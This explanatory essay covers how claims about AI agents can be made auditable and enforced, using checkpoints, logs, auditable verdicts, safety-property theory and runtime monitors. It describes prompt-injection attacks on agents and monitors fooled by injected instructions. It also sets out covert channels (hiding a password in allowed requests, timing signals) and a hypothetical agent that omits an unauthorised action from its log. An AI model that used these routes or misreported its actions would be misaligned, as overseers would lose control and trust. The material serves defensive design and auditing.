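# Guarantees claimed for AI-governed systems and how they are tested

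## What an AI-governed system is and what it promises

In an AI-governed system, artificial intelligence makes or carries out decisions that have effects outside the system, under written rules that define what it may do. The AI is usually an agent, a language model connected to tools that let it send emails, change records or order payments. Designers may promise that no AI decision takes effect without explicit authorisation, that every decision is explained, and that every breach of the rules is detected.

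Public bodies already use AI in this way, or close to it. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* describes a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses machine-generated risk scores to help screen cases, and systems in Los Angeles and New York that adjust traffic signals without waiting for a person to approve each change. The article treats both as delegated authority. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for an industry body, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, uses a narrower definition. It says a system exercises authority when it commits resources or changes something in the world, but not when it only advises, however much it influences the outcome. Under that definition, only the traffic systems exercise authority.

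Bucci and Lu also separate what a system can do from what it has the right to do. An agent connected to a payment service can pay anyone, but it has the right to do so only if a person or institution that holds that right gives it to the agent. Silent authority is power that an AI exercises without valid permission, and it appears wherever nothing stops the agent from doing everything it technically can.

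### A refund office and its parts

The following example is constructed. No such office exists, and its figures are only there to make the later arithmetic concrete.

A city office refunds residents who have paid too much. Its AI agents decide the claims and order about 10,000 payments a month. The rules require each payment to fall within a grant that an official approved beforehand and that names the payee and a maximum amount. A grant is a record in which someone entitled to permit a stated action does so in advance, within stated limits. The payments are the office's protected actions, meaning actions with an outside effect that the rules allow only with authorisation.

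Suppose a resident of this constructed city paid $180 twice for the same parking permit and wants one payment back. An official approves a grant that names her and sets a maximum of $200. The AI agent examines her claim, decides that she is owed $180 and requests the payment. The request goes to the checkpoint, a component outside the AI that allows or refuses each protected action before it takes effect. The checkpoint finds a grant that covers this payee and amount, and passes the order to the city's bank. The log records the request, the grant, the outcome and the agent's reasons. A separate program, the detector, searches the records for breaches of the written rules and sends what it flags to people who receive its reports. They can stop the agents, recover money and tell the resident what went wrong.

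Real designs look much like this. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a product that their own company runs in private pilots. The agent must ask a policy engine for permission before each action, and every answer goes into a signed record. They report the design and its costs but no measured results. Two of their arguments explain the refund office's design. They argue that a check inside the agent's own software is weak because the same team changes both the check and the agent, in the same release and under the same pressure. They also argue that a rule allowing an agent to reach the payments service leaves open which payments it may make, which is why the refund office's grants name a payee and an amount. GovStack's *Principles for AI Implementations*, written for digital government services, would go further and tie an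 agent's access to a named owner, a fixed scope and a strict period of validity.

The official must approve a refund before it is paid, because an official who could only override the system might correct a wrong refund only after somebody noticed it, when the money had already left. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes systems in which people can override an output from systems in which certain actions cannot go ahead until a person has judged them.

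Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, accepts a single advance approval for a defined batch, so an official need not approve nearly 500 constructed payments a day one by one. This is partly because item-by-item approval may invite automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without really checking it.

### The three promises

**No silent AI authority** means that every protected action has a valid grant behind it. Residents are not subject to decisions that no official permitted and no official will answer for, and the city's money is not spent merely because an agent was able to send it.

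**No unexplained decisions** means that every decision comes with the reasons that actually produced it. A resident whose claim fails can then see whether to dispute a wrong date, a missing receipt, or the rule itself. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* holds that the explanation must record the reasoning as it occurred, not summarize it afterwards. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes a political argument for the same promise, that those who use computers to exercise serious power over citizens must be able to explain their decision systems to a reasonably competent citizen, or the power loses part of its legitimacy. One of the paper's examples is an Australian federal algorithm that averaged people's incomes. It took a class action to reveal that the algorithm applied a rule that, according to the paper, had been "explicitly deemed unconstitutional"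 in the 1990s.

**No undetected violations** means that whenever the system breaks one of its rules, the detector flags it and a responsible person learns of it. This spares people errors that continue for months because nobody knows about them. It also gives a wronged resident some chance of a remedy even if she never suspected a problem.

None of these phrases has a settled technical meaning, and no standard or research paper appears to define them. The nearest match is a guarantee headed "No Silent Authority" in *Transparency Guarantees*, a page from the volunteer project Humanity Framework. It forbids systems from acting invisibly or hiding how they escalate a decision, but it doesn't require them to have permission to act. An agent that openly paid out money without permission would comply with the page's wording but still break the promise as the refund office needs it.

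The same promises also appear in different words. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws on New Zealand law, recommends an unchangeable record of every automated decision that affects a person, including the legal authority for the decision and a statement of reasons. It also recommends real-time monitoring and a way to escalate problems. Zhao lists six claims that operators commonly make about their agents, including that a person approves every external transmission and that the logs are complete and tamper-proof.

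Standards bodies have begun work on permissions. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, asks for comments on a project that would apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would also look at logs that trace an agent's action back to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has a draft on agent identity that was still a work in progress in September 2026. For now, anyone who makes one of the three promises also has to define it.

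### Identity, permission and records

A handful of ideas from computer security recur whenever someone tests these promises.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that party may do what it requests. An agent can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, a refund agent might prove its identity and then ask to pay someone who isn't named in any grant.

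A credential is what a person or program presents to prove its identity. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, an agent's credential expires within minutes, so the operator can end the agent's access by not issuing another. They warn against letting an agent use an employee's credential, because every later log would record the agent's actions as the employee's.

A log records what happened, when, and at whose request, with each entry written as the event occurs. Its value as evidence depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it, so Zhao wants the writer of each record named in advance.

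A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

A digital signature is a value that the writer of an entry computes from the entry and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since.

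### What makes a checkpoint trustworthy

The first promise leans heavily on the checkpoint, and the usual criteria for a good one are more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat that most concerned the study's panel was a malicious user who had legitimate access to the machine and could program a way around its controls. The study proposed what it called a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of authorised uses. It set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

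- It must always be invoked. If the check stands aside for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. The modern name for the property is complete mediation: every route to a protected action passes through the checkpoint. If a maintenance script in the refund office could order payments directly, the city would have to vet that script as strictly as the checkpoint itself.
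- It must be tamper-proof. A refund agent that could edit the list of grants could authorise itself, and the check would then mean nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it is always invoked.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of checkpoint. But when a program needed input or output, it called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the checkpoint, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As for tampering, testers had already broken into the system several times.

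Many operators state an agent's limits in its prompt, the text of instructions that the model reads before it starts. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) judge that such rules meet none of the three requirements. In the coding agents they studied, the operator's instructions, the user's request and any file the agent opens all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart. By default, the model's output runs with the user's full authority. A line in the prompt that forbids payment without a grant is therefore not a checkpoint, although it may well make breaches rarer. Using a second AI model for the check does not obviously help. Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor receives text that the agent controls, and a large model is hardly small enough to analyse completely.

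The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* argues that a permission nobody evaluates at the moment of action is only a recommendation, because the conditions that made it valid may have changed. For example, a refund checkpoint that looked up grants only once each morning would keep paying refunds under a grant that an official withdrew at noon.

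Anderson's study assumed that the system had already authenticated every user, and it left physical security and the protection of communication lines to other measures.

### Why undetected violations are a special case

An auditor who doubts the first two promises can pick any payment the refund office made, search for the grant, and read the explanation. The bank keeps its own list of payments, so the auditor can also check whether any are missing from the office's log.

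Nobody has a corresponding list of violations. An auditor could build one for the grant rule by comparing the bank's payments with the grants. But if the office also has a rule against refusing valid claims, a breach of that rule produces no payment to compare, only a refusal that looks like every other refusal. If the detector misses that breach, the auditor can't count it from these records.

The difficulty shows up in simple arithmetic. Let V be the number of violations in a month and m the detector's miss rate, the share of real violations that it fails to flag. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags to expect is

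F = V × (1 − m).

The people who receive the reports see only F. If F is zero, V may also be zero, or m may be 1, in which case the detector misses every violation and V could be any number. F can also be zero when the detector catches some violations. If there are five violations and the detector misses each one independently with probability 0.9, the chance that it finds none is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. An F of zero becomes informative only once somebody has measured m separately, for instance by planting violations and counting how many the detector finds.

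Zhao proves a more general version of the point. If an agent sends three emails, two with valid grants and one without, and leaves the third out of its log, the log is identical to that of an agent that sent only the first two. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both agents. Either definite verdict would be wrong about one of them, so the only sound answer is that the log is not enough to decide.

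Anderson had reached much the same conclusion about "tiger teams", the groups that tried to break into computers to test them. A team that succeeds has found a flaw, but if it fails, "the security state of the system is unknown". Similarly, one breach that the detector missed and a resident's complaint revealed is enough to refute the promise of no undetected violations, but a year of empty lists from the detector cannot establish it on its own.

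## Rewriting a promise so that records can settle it

An auditor at the refund office can't check the promise of no silent AI authority because it doesn't specify which payments it covers, which version of the rules applies, or which records would show that the office had broken it. Published claims about AI often have this defect. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims by 12 AI model developers in 16 public documents and judged that outsiders could directly verify only 21 percent from the information released with the claims.

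### What to fix before reading any record

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when someone has specified four things before any verdict:

- The policy and its version. If the city changes its refund rules in the middle of a month, a payment that would have complied on Monday may be a breach on Tuesday.
- The actions and the period. "Every payment in May" is a different claim from "every payment above $100 since the system started".
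- The records that would settle the claim and the writer of each. The auditor must also be able to obtain them.
- The decision rule, which lays down what the auditor has to find in the records to reach each verdict.

The method adapts professional assurance standards, under which auditors ask about criteria and evidence before they accept a job. The promise "Our agent is safe" fails this test before the auditor examines any records.

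The period and the rule have to be set before anyone sees the records, because anyone who picks them afterward can pick whatever gives a good result. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, accepts a verdict only if everything that decides it was chosen before the measurement. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, built this into a tool that checks claims about tests of AI agents. Before the first of 30 test runs began, they signed a list of all 30. When they later withheld the final record of one run, the tool reported coverage as inconclusive instead of passing the other 29. They acknowledge that whoever draws up the list can still choose a biased set of runs.

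The refund office can't list its May payments in April because it doesn't know which residents will claim. But it can settle in April what counts as a May payment, and later use that definition to select the payments from the bank's list.

### The three verdicts

For a claim that every action in scope meets a stated policy, Zhao defines three verdicts.

The claim is **contradicted** when the records establish that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. Often the violation is that something required, such as a grant, was missing. The record that should contain the missing item must then be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the item could have existed without being recorded.

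The claim is **supported** when evidence of coverage shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms.

In every other case, the auditor marks the claim **undecidable** and names the missing record. An office that gets this verdict may have followed its rules perfectly, because the verdict means only that a record is missing.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had already classified single actions in a similar way, as complying, violating or undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can tell from those records whether the rule was followed, however many events they hold. If the refund office's records gave the amount of each payment but not the payee, for example, the auditor could not confirm for any of the 10,000 constructed payments that the money went to the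 person named in the grant.

### One claim about emails, five states of the evidence

Zhao gives a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". That sentence doesn't specify a policy version, period, record or writer, so Zhao's worksheet replaces it with the narrower claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7.

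P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server logs the grants it issues, and a mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. The case then varies which of these logs the auditor has.

In **state A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent may email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer, and that someone set up an approval step. The auditor cannot settle the claim about March because a configuration contains no record of any email.

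In **State B**, all three records agree about one email. The agent named a grant in its log. The server logged a user's approval of that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and four seconds later the gateway logged the delivery with a hash it had computed itself. This email met P-7. The claim about March remains unsettled until the auditor has matched every other delivery the same way.

In **State C**, the records contradict the March claim. The agent's log shows an email to a press address, and the gateway confirms its delivery. The agent's log also shows a click on a confirmation button in the agent's chat window, but it names no grant. The server's log decides the verdict because it is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved a grant, and it contains none for this email. The click doesn't change the verdict, since P-7 requires a grant tied to the recipient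 and the attachment.

In **state D**, the agent's log again shows no grant for an email, but this time the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Perhaps nobody approved a grant, or perhaps somebody did and the evidence was lost. The verdict for this email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

The verdict in **state E** is undecidable with the available records. The agent's log, signed and hash-chained, passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway lists four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. People can use that account too, so the gateway's entry doesn't establish that the agent sent the fourth email. In state C, the agent's own log contained the email, which removed that doubt. Here, settling the verdict requires another record that shows who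 the sender was, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway.

The firm can at least learn from the undecidable states what to record next time. Zhao has not tried the method on a real agent, but proposes testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the wrong verdict.

### Why some records can never settle a claim

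The reason state D is undecidable also explains the earlier example of the agent that left its third email out of its log. Zhao proves it as a lemma about "worlds". A world is one complete history of the period, including what happened and what the records contain. A decision rule can read only the records, and it is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when the claim is true.

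Two worlds can have identical records even though the claim is true in one and false in the other. In state D, the server lost the log in both worlds, but a person approved the grant in only one. The rule reads the same records in both, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where nobody approved the grant, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where someone did, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

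Zhu and Chang state the matching condition for evidence that is good enough. Let E(w) be the evidence that a history w leaves behind, and let c(w) be true or false according to whether the claim holds in w. The evidence suffices for the claim exactly when, for any two possible histories w₁ and w₂,

E(w₁) = E(w₂) implies c(w₁) = c(w₂).

Zhu and Chang applied the condition to twelve claims about simulated sales between AI agents. The final scores, full transcripts with the outcomes, and a generic signed receipt each settled none of the claims. The complete set of records settled all twelve, but Zhu and Chang had designed it for those claims.

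Before the system runs, anyone drafting a claim can check whether records could settle it. They try to describe two histories that would leave the same records, with the claim true in one and false in the other. If such a pair exists, the claim needs another record or a narrower scope.

### One exception refutes, but support needs every action

A single email was enough to contradict the March claim, and Zhao proves that this holds in general. The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter those records.

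If the records show an action in scope and a complete grant log has no grant covering it, the claim is false. The action happened, and any grant for it would be in the log. This holds whatever the agent did with its other emails and however many other records are missing.

Support is much harder to obtain. If the agent could have sent an unauthorised email and left it out of its log without changing any independent record, the lemma applies and no sound rule can return "supported", even if the log is signed. The auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any violating action, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through.

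In the hypothetical refund office with 10,000 payments, one payment without a grant contradicts the claim, even if the other 9,999 match their grants. If those 9,999 match but the grant record for the last payment is lost, the records cannot show whether the claim is true.

This gives a careless or dishonest operator an advantage, since losing the grant log also removes the evidence that could have shown it broke its promise. Anyone relying on the promise should therefore treat "undecidable" as a failure to show that the promise holds, though it would be unfair to report that result as a breach.

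### What the design guarantees and what deployment can refute

Designers often say that their systems are compliant by construction, and this can be true in a limited sense. Goujon, an engineer at IBM France, takes unusual care to separate that limited sense from the broader one in two of the promises made for the AAM/5C model, a reference design for large organisations that use AI agents to help run their computer systems. The book presenting the model is conceptual, has not been peer reviewed, and reports no measurements.

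The promise about records has two parts:

- H7a: the checkpoint enters every act that it admits in the log before forwarding it.
- H7b: no act that took effect is missing from the log.

H7a follows from the specification, which requires the checkpoint to reject any act it cannot log. No measurement could refute it, as Goujon acknowledges. H7b could be false, and an auditor can test it by comparing the log with a separate list of acts collected where they take effect. For the refund office, that would be the bank.

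The promise about authorisation divides along the same line:

- H8a: every act that the checkpoint admits carries permission tied to a favourable decision under the signed policy in force when the system issued the permission.
- H8b: no act bypasses the checkpoint.

Again H8a follows from the design, while one observed bypass refutes H8b, even if the act in question had permission.

H7a and H8a cover only what the checkpoint "admits", so both would remain true even if a refund agent found a way to pay people without going through it. Both also depend on the assumptions that the checkpoint works correctly and is on every path, that the signing keys are safe, and that the act carried out is the same one the checkpoint verified. Goujon writes that the two statements "guarantee nothing" outside those assumptions.

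The reason for the split is that an instrument that can't detect violations can easily seem to confirm a promise of zero violations. If the policy engine reports none, it may have checked only the acts submitted to it. Goujon also rejects a softer target such as 99 percent compliance, because a system could meet it while breaking the promise. The comparison with an outside list also misses some acts, namely those that an agent causes a person or a script to carry out under their own identity. Goujon therefore wants any count of zero published with a statement of how much the outside list covers.

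### The refund office's promises as checkable claims

The refund office can now replace its three promises. The whole example is invented, including the dates, the deadlines and version 4 of the refund rules.

**No silent AI authority** becomes:

> Every payment from the refund account between 1 and 31 May 2026 was made under a grant that an official had approved beforehand under version 4 of the refund rules. The grant named the payee and was still in force at the time of payment, and the total paid under it stayed within its maximum.

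The bank writes the list of payments, and a city department that doesn't run the agents keeps the register of grants. If the register is complete, one payment without a valid grant in it contradicts the claim. The records support the claim if the bank's list is complete and every payment on it matches a valid grant.

The claim covers every payment from the account, whoever ordered it, so doubt about the sender in state E doesn't affect it. Goujon similarly counts any act of unproven origin as an agent's act. Covering every payment means that refunds ordered by staff also need grants, or a separate account. The claim also limits the total paid under each grant. If it limited only single payments, the resident who was owed $180 under a $200 grant could receive $180 five times without a breach.

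**No unexplained decisions** needs two claims, because a program can check whether an explanation exists but can't tell from the text whether it is true:

> For every refund claim the agents decided between 1 and 31 May 2026, the log holds a statement written at the time of the decision. Each statement gives the outcome, the facts and the rule behind it, the AI's role, and how to appeal.

> The facts and the rule in each statement are the ones that produced the decision.

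The statement's contents are borrowed from two European laws discussed in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026). Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that restrict someone's content to state the facts, the grounds and the possibilities for redress. Bank records can't be used to check that every decision has a statement, because a refusal produces no payment. The independent record here is the city's web portal, run by another department, which lists every claim received and every decision sent.

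Brandes separates four questions about a record: whether it has the required form, whether it is specific enough for a reader to use, whether it is true, and whether the decision was right. Generic mechanical checks can answer only the question of form. Brandes planted one defect in each of 164 variants of three artificial records. A standard format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others, including one in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were blank. A program would therefore pass a refund statement that gave "did not meet the criteria" as its reason. The office could test whether statements are usable by adapting Goujon's proposed test, in which someone uninvolved in a decision tries to work out from the record alone why it happened, which options the system discarded and which policy allowed it. Checking whether the stated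 reasons are true requires tests on the agents themselves.

**No undetected violations** gets a recipient and a deadline:

> The detector flagged every payment made between 1 and 31 May 2026 that broke the grant rule, and the city's head of internal audit received a report identifying each of these payments within 24 hours of the money leaving the account.

The time limit runs from when the money leaves. If it ran from detection, the office could find a breach after a year, report it within the hour and still keep its promise. Because the claim uses the word "received", the deciding record is internal audit's register of incoming reports rather than the detector's own list of sent messages.

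The auditor compares the bank's payments with the grants, without relying on the detector, to determine which reports should have arrived. A single breach that the detector failed to flag, or that is missing from a complete register at the deadline, contradicts the claim. If there were no breaches in May, the claim is true, but the audit doesn't show whether the detector works.

The promise covers only the grant rule because no record lists every valid claim that was refused. For wrongful refusals, the office would do better to publish a measured miss rate than to promise that it catches every one.

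Goujon's split applies to all three promises:

| Promise | What the design can guarantee, under its assumptions | What deployment can refute | Where the refuting evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No silent AI authority | The checkpoint passes no payment order without a valid grant | No payment leaves the account without passing the checkpoint | The bank's list of payments |
| No unexplained decisions | The system sends no decision until the log holds a statement with every required field | The stated facts and rule produced the decision | Tests on the agents |
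| No undetected violations | The detector sends every flag to internal audit | Every breach leads to a flag, and its report arrives in time | The comparison of payments with grants, and internal audit's register |

### What stays out of reach

Zhao's worksheet has a line for what a claim cannot settle even when every record is present. For the refund office it would include the following:

- What the approving official understood. An official who approves a grant without reading the claim leaves the same entry in the register as one who studied it for an hour.
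- Who is legally responsible. The records can show that a payment had no grant, but whether the official, the office or the supplier of the agent is liable is a separate judgment.
- Actions that no record covers. If an agent found a way to pay residents from a different city account, the list for the refund account would not show it.
- Rules that turn on meaning. Zhao's example is a rule that an agent "discloses no identifying information". The fields of a log can't decide such a rule, and the same is true of a rule that agents must treat residents fairly.
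- Whether a decision was right. Brandes deliberately leaves this out of the definition of a sufficient record. A refusal can have a complete and truthful explanation and still rest on a bad reading of the receipt.

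## What can be prevented, what can be proved and what can only be detected

The refund office now has claims that an auditor can check, but it still has to decide how to make them true. It can block a breach before it takes effect, as the checkpoint does when it rejects a payment order without a grant. It can prove mathematically that a breach is impossible under stated assumptions. Or it can let actions go ahead and search the records for breaches afterwards, as the detector does. Blocking is the most attractive option because the money never leaves, so nobody has to recover it. But not every rule can be enforced by blocking, and computer scientists have had a theory of which ones can since 2000.

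### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor, in this theory, is a component that watches a program's actions as they happen and can intervene. The refund office's checkpoint is one. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that see only the actions so far and have a single remedy, which is to stop the program when its next action would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections belong to this class. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

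- It judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it to other runs that might have happened.
- A run that breaks the rule stays in breach whatever happens next. If a later step could repair the breach, the monitor would still have to stop the run, because the program might end before that step.
- Every breach shows after a finite number of steps, since a monitor can't wait forever before it acts.

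Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. The term is technical and means roughly that some specified bad thing never happens.

Access control is a safety property, because every forbidden run contains a point at which someone attempts a forbidden operation. Availability is not a safety property if it means that nobody waits forever for a resource, because however long a user has waited, the resource might still come. Schneider points out that it becomes one if there is a maximum waiting time, because the breach is then complete as soon as the time runs out. Rules about information flow, which limit what an observer can infer, are not safety properties either, because whether an observer learned a secret in one run depends partly on what the observer would have seen in other runs, where the secret was different.

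Monitors that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, they can't prevent a missed deadline, because they can't stop time from passing.

Enforcement can also be too crude. A checkpoint that refused all 10,000 of the constructed monthly payments would never pay anyone without a grant, but it would not pay anyone with a grant either. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) therefore require that a monitor's output always obey the rule (soundness) and that a run that already obeyed the rule come out with its meaning unchanged (transparency).

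They then let the monitor suppress an action without stopping the program and insert actions on the program's behalf, and proved that such monitors can enforce strictly more than safety properties. Suppose, in the constructed office, that every payment needs a matching entry in the city's ledger, and that the agent orders the payment before it writes the entry. The run breaks this rule until the agent writes the entry, so a monitor that can only stop the agent has to stop it at the payment. One that can suppress and insert actions holds the payment back until the agent writes the entry, and then releases both.

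### Holding an action until there is more evidence

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents. In its example, an agent sets up a software project by following an online guide, which includes a step to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate guides include the same step. A monitor that must decide at once will either block ordinary work or risk letting in a malicious script.

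Kairos can also defer, putting the script in a temporary copy of the files and letting the agent carry on. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's secret key to an outsider. The written policy blocks that request. A separate decision-maker called the oracle, which is a language model by default but can be a person, then discards the script, leaving the real files unchanged.

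The agent runs inside a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and the monitor runs outside it. Outgoing requests can wait at the boundary while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply straight away, the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

Hempel and colleagues guarantee that every effect passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside sees a refused effect. These guarantees hold for any agent, provided the virtual machine has no way out except through the monitor, the monitor and its host work correctly, and the company that supplies the agent's model doesn't collude with an attacker. They measured, rather than guaranteed, whether the monitor releases the right effects, because that depends on the policy and the oracle.

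On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent, running on the 2025 model GPT-4.1, completed 85.1 percent of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without any defence. A strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve was about as secure but completed only 42.7 percent, so deferral made the agent more useful but not more secure. In a different test, where an attacker rewrote its instructions over six rounds, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded. These attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle mistook the document's instructions for the user's own.

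These figures are weak evidence of whether the guarantee holds. The benchmarks simulate an agent's tools in memory, so there was no real boundary for an agent to get around. Each configuration also ran only once.

### Placing the refund office's promises

**No silent AI authority** is a safety property. It is breached as soon as a payment goes out without a valid grant, and a later grant can't repair the breach because the claim requires approval beforehand. The checkpoint can identify such a payment before it goes out, using the order, the register of grants and the total already paid under each grant. The office should therefore prevent these breaches. If a payment bypasses the checkpoint, however, the office can only detect it afterwards by checking the bank's list.

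**No unexplained decisions** contains two claims. One is that every decision has a written statement. This is a safety property, and the system can enforce it by holding back each decision until the statement is in the log.

The claim that the stated facts and rule *produced* the decision is not a safety property, because it depends on a run that never took place. If a missing receipt produced a refusal, the agent would presumably have decided differently with the receipt in front of it. Information flow presents the same obstacle. Schneider observes that monitors claiming to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule instead, and the office could do the same. For instance, a simple program could compute every decision from the facts in the statement. Those facts would then produce the outcome, although the agent would still choose which facts to enter. If the agents make the decisions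 themselves, the office has to test them.

The 24-hour deadline makes **no undetected violations** a safety property, because without it a missing report could always still arrive later. The checkpoint can't enforce this guarantee by refusing actions, since stopping the agents neither delays the deadline nor delivers a report. A monitor that could insert actions might send the report itself, but only for a breach it recognised, and it would have refused any such payment that came to it. That leaves the detector to find breaches that the checkpoint wrongly allowed or that bypassed it, and the office can only measure how often detection fails.

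### A theorem about the checkpoint

When a monitor can enforce a rule, researchers can sometimes prove that the monitor never lets a breach through. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) does this for agents that attack computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. In the paper's running example, an agent may test the websites under example.com. It may send at most 10,000 requests, using only two kinds that fetch information, and may report only to the operator's dashboard.

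An event e is one attempted effect, such as a network request, with its details. A trace τ is a finite sequence of events. Given a contract C, an event is admissible after τ, written Adm(e, τ, C), if all of the following hold:

- its target is within the contract's scope;
- the contract allows this kind of effect;
- the contract doesn't also forbid it, since a prohibition overrides a permission;
- its cost, added to the cost of everything in τ, stays within every budget;
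- any disclosure declared for it goes to a permitted recipient.

A trace satisfies the contract, written τ ⊨ C, if each of its events was admissible after the ones before it. The monitor takes the agent's proposed events in order, lets through each one that is admissible after those it has already let through, and drops the rest. If P is the sequence of proposals and Run_C(P) is what gets through, the theorem is:

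For every finite P, Run_C(P) ⊨ C.

The proof is by induction. Before the first proposal the trace is empty, and an empty trace satisfies any contract. Suppose the events let through so far satisfy C. If the monitor refuses the next proposed event, the trace stays the same. If the monitor allows it, the event was admissible after exactly that trace, so the longer trace satisfies C too.

The agent's only role in the theorem is to supply P, and the theorem holds for every P, so it needs no assumption about how the agent behaves. In the example, a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's findings to an attacker. The attacker's address is out of scope, so the monitor refuses the request whether the agent was hijacked, deceitful or confused.

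All the assumptions concern the checkpoint. David and colleagues' Effect Observability Assumption requires every real effect of the modelled kinds to reach the monitor as a correct event before the effect happens. If the monitor refuses an effect, it must not happen. They also assume that the monitor works correctly and that nobody can tamper with it, much as Anderson required in 1972.

The theorem covers only modelled effects because the monitor receives only the fields of each event. In the web example, these include the destination, the type of request and its size, but not the particular page or the content sent. An agent could hide a stolen password in the text of an allowed request, and the trace would be identical to that of a harmless one. It could also encode a message in the delays between requests.

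David and colleagues show that if an agent's tools may be arbitrary programs, no general method can establish in advance whether they will ever attempt a forbidden action. Someone could write a tool that simulates another program and attempts a forbidden action only if that program finishes. A method that could judge every such tool could also determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable in general. The monitor avoids it because it only has to judge one event at a time.

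### A proof for every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require an agent to submit a formal proof with each action that the action keeps the contract's conditions true. The parties to the contract set these conditions, for example that a trip costs no more than 2,000 euros including fees. A system called the Airlock works out the statement that needs proof, checks the agent's proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

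Leaving out an allowance for delays, the statement runs as follows. Let v be what the agent can see of the current state, C(s) mean that state s complies with the contract, and D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, an action with input i that starts in s may pass through or end in s′. Then for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s):

there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′).

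The agent must therefore allow for everything it can't see and for every result that the model permits. At least one s′ must exist, because otherwise an action that the model didn't cover at all would pass automatically.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every instant while it runs, whatever requests and proofs an agent submits. They assume that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, that the models cover every state the real tools can reach, that the Airlock starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between actions, and that the Airlock runs as specified.

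The theorem still covers only recorded states. Recorded spending can be within budget while a hotel adds a charge that nobody recorded. Extending the theorem to the world requires two assumptions. Fidelity means that the records remain a valid description of the world, and adequacy means that a world matching compliant records is safe in the sense the parties intended. In the paper's travel example, a hotel needs a rating of at least 7 from an AI model that both parties chose beforehand. The agent can prove that the recorded rating is 7, but not that the hotel is good.

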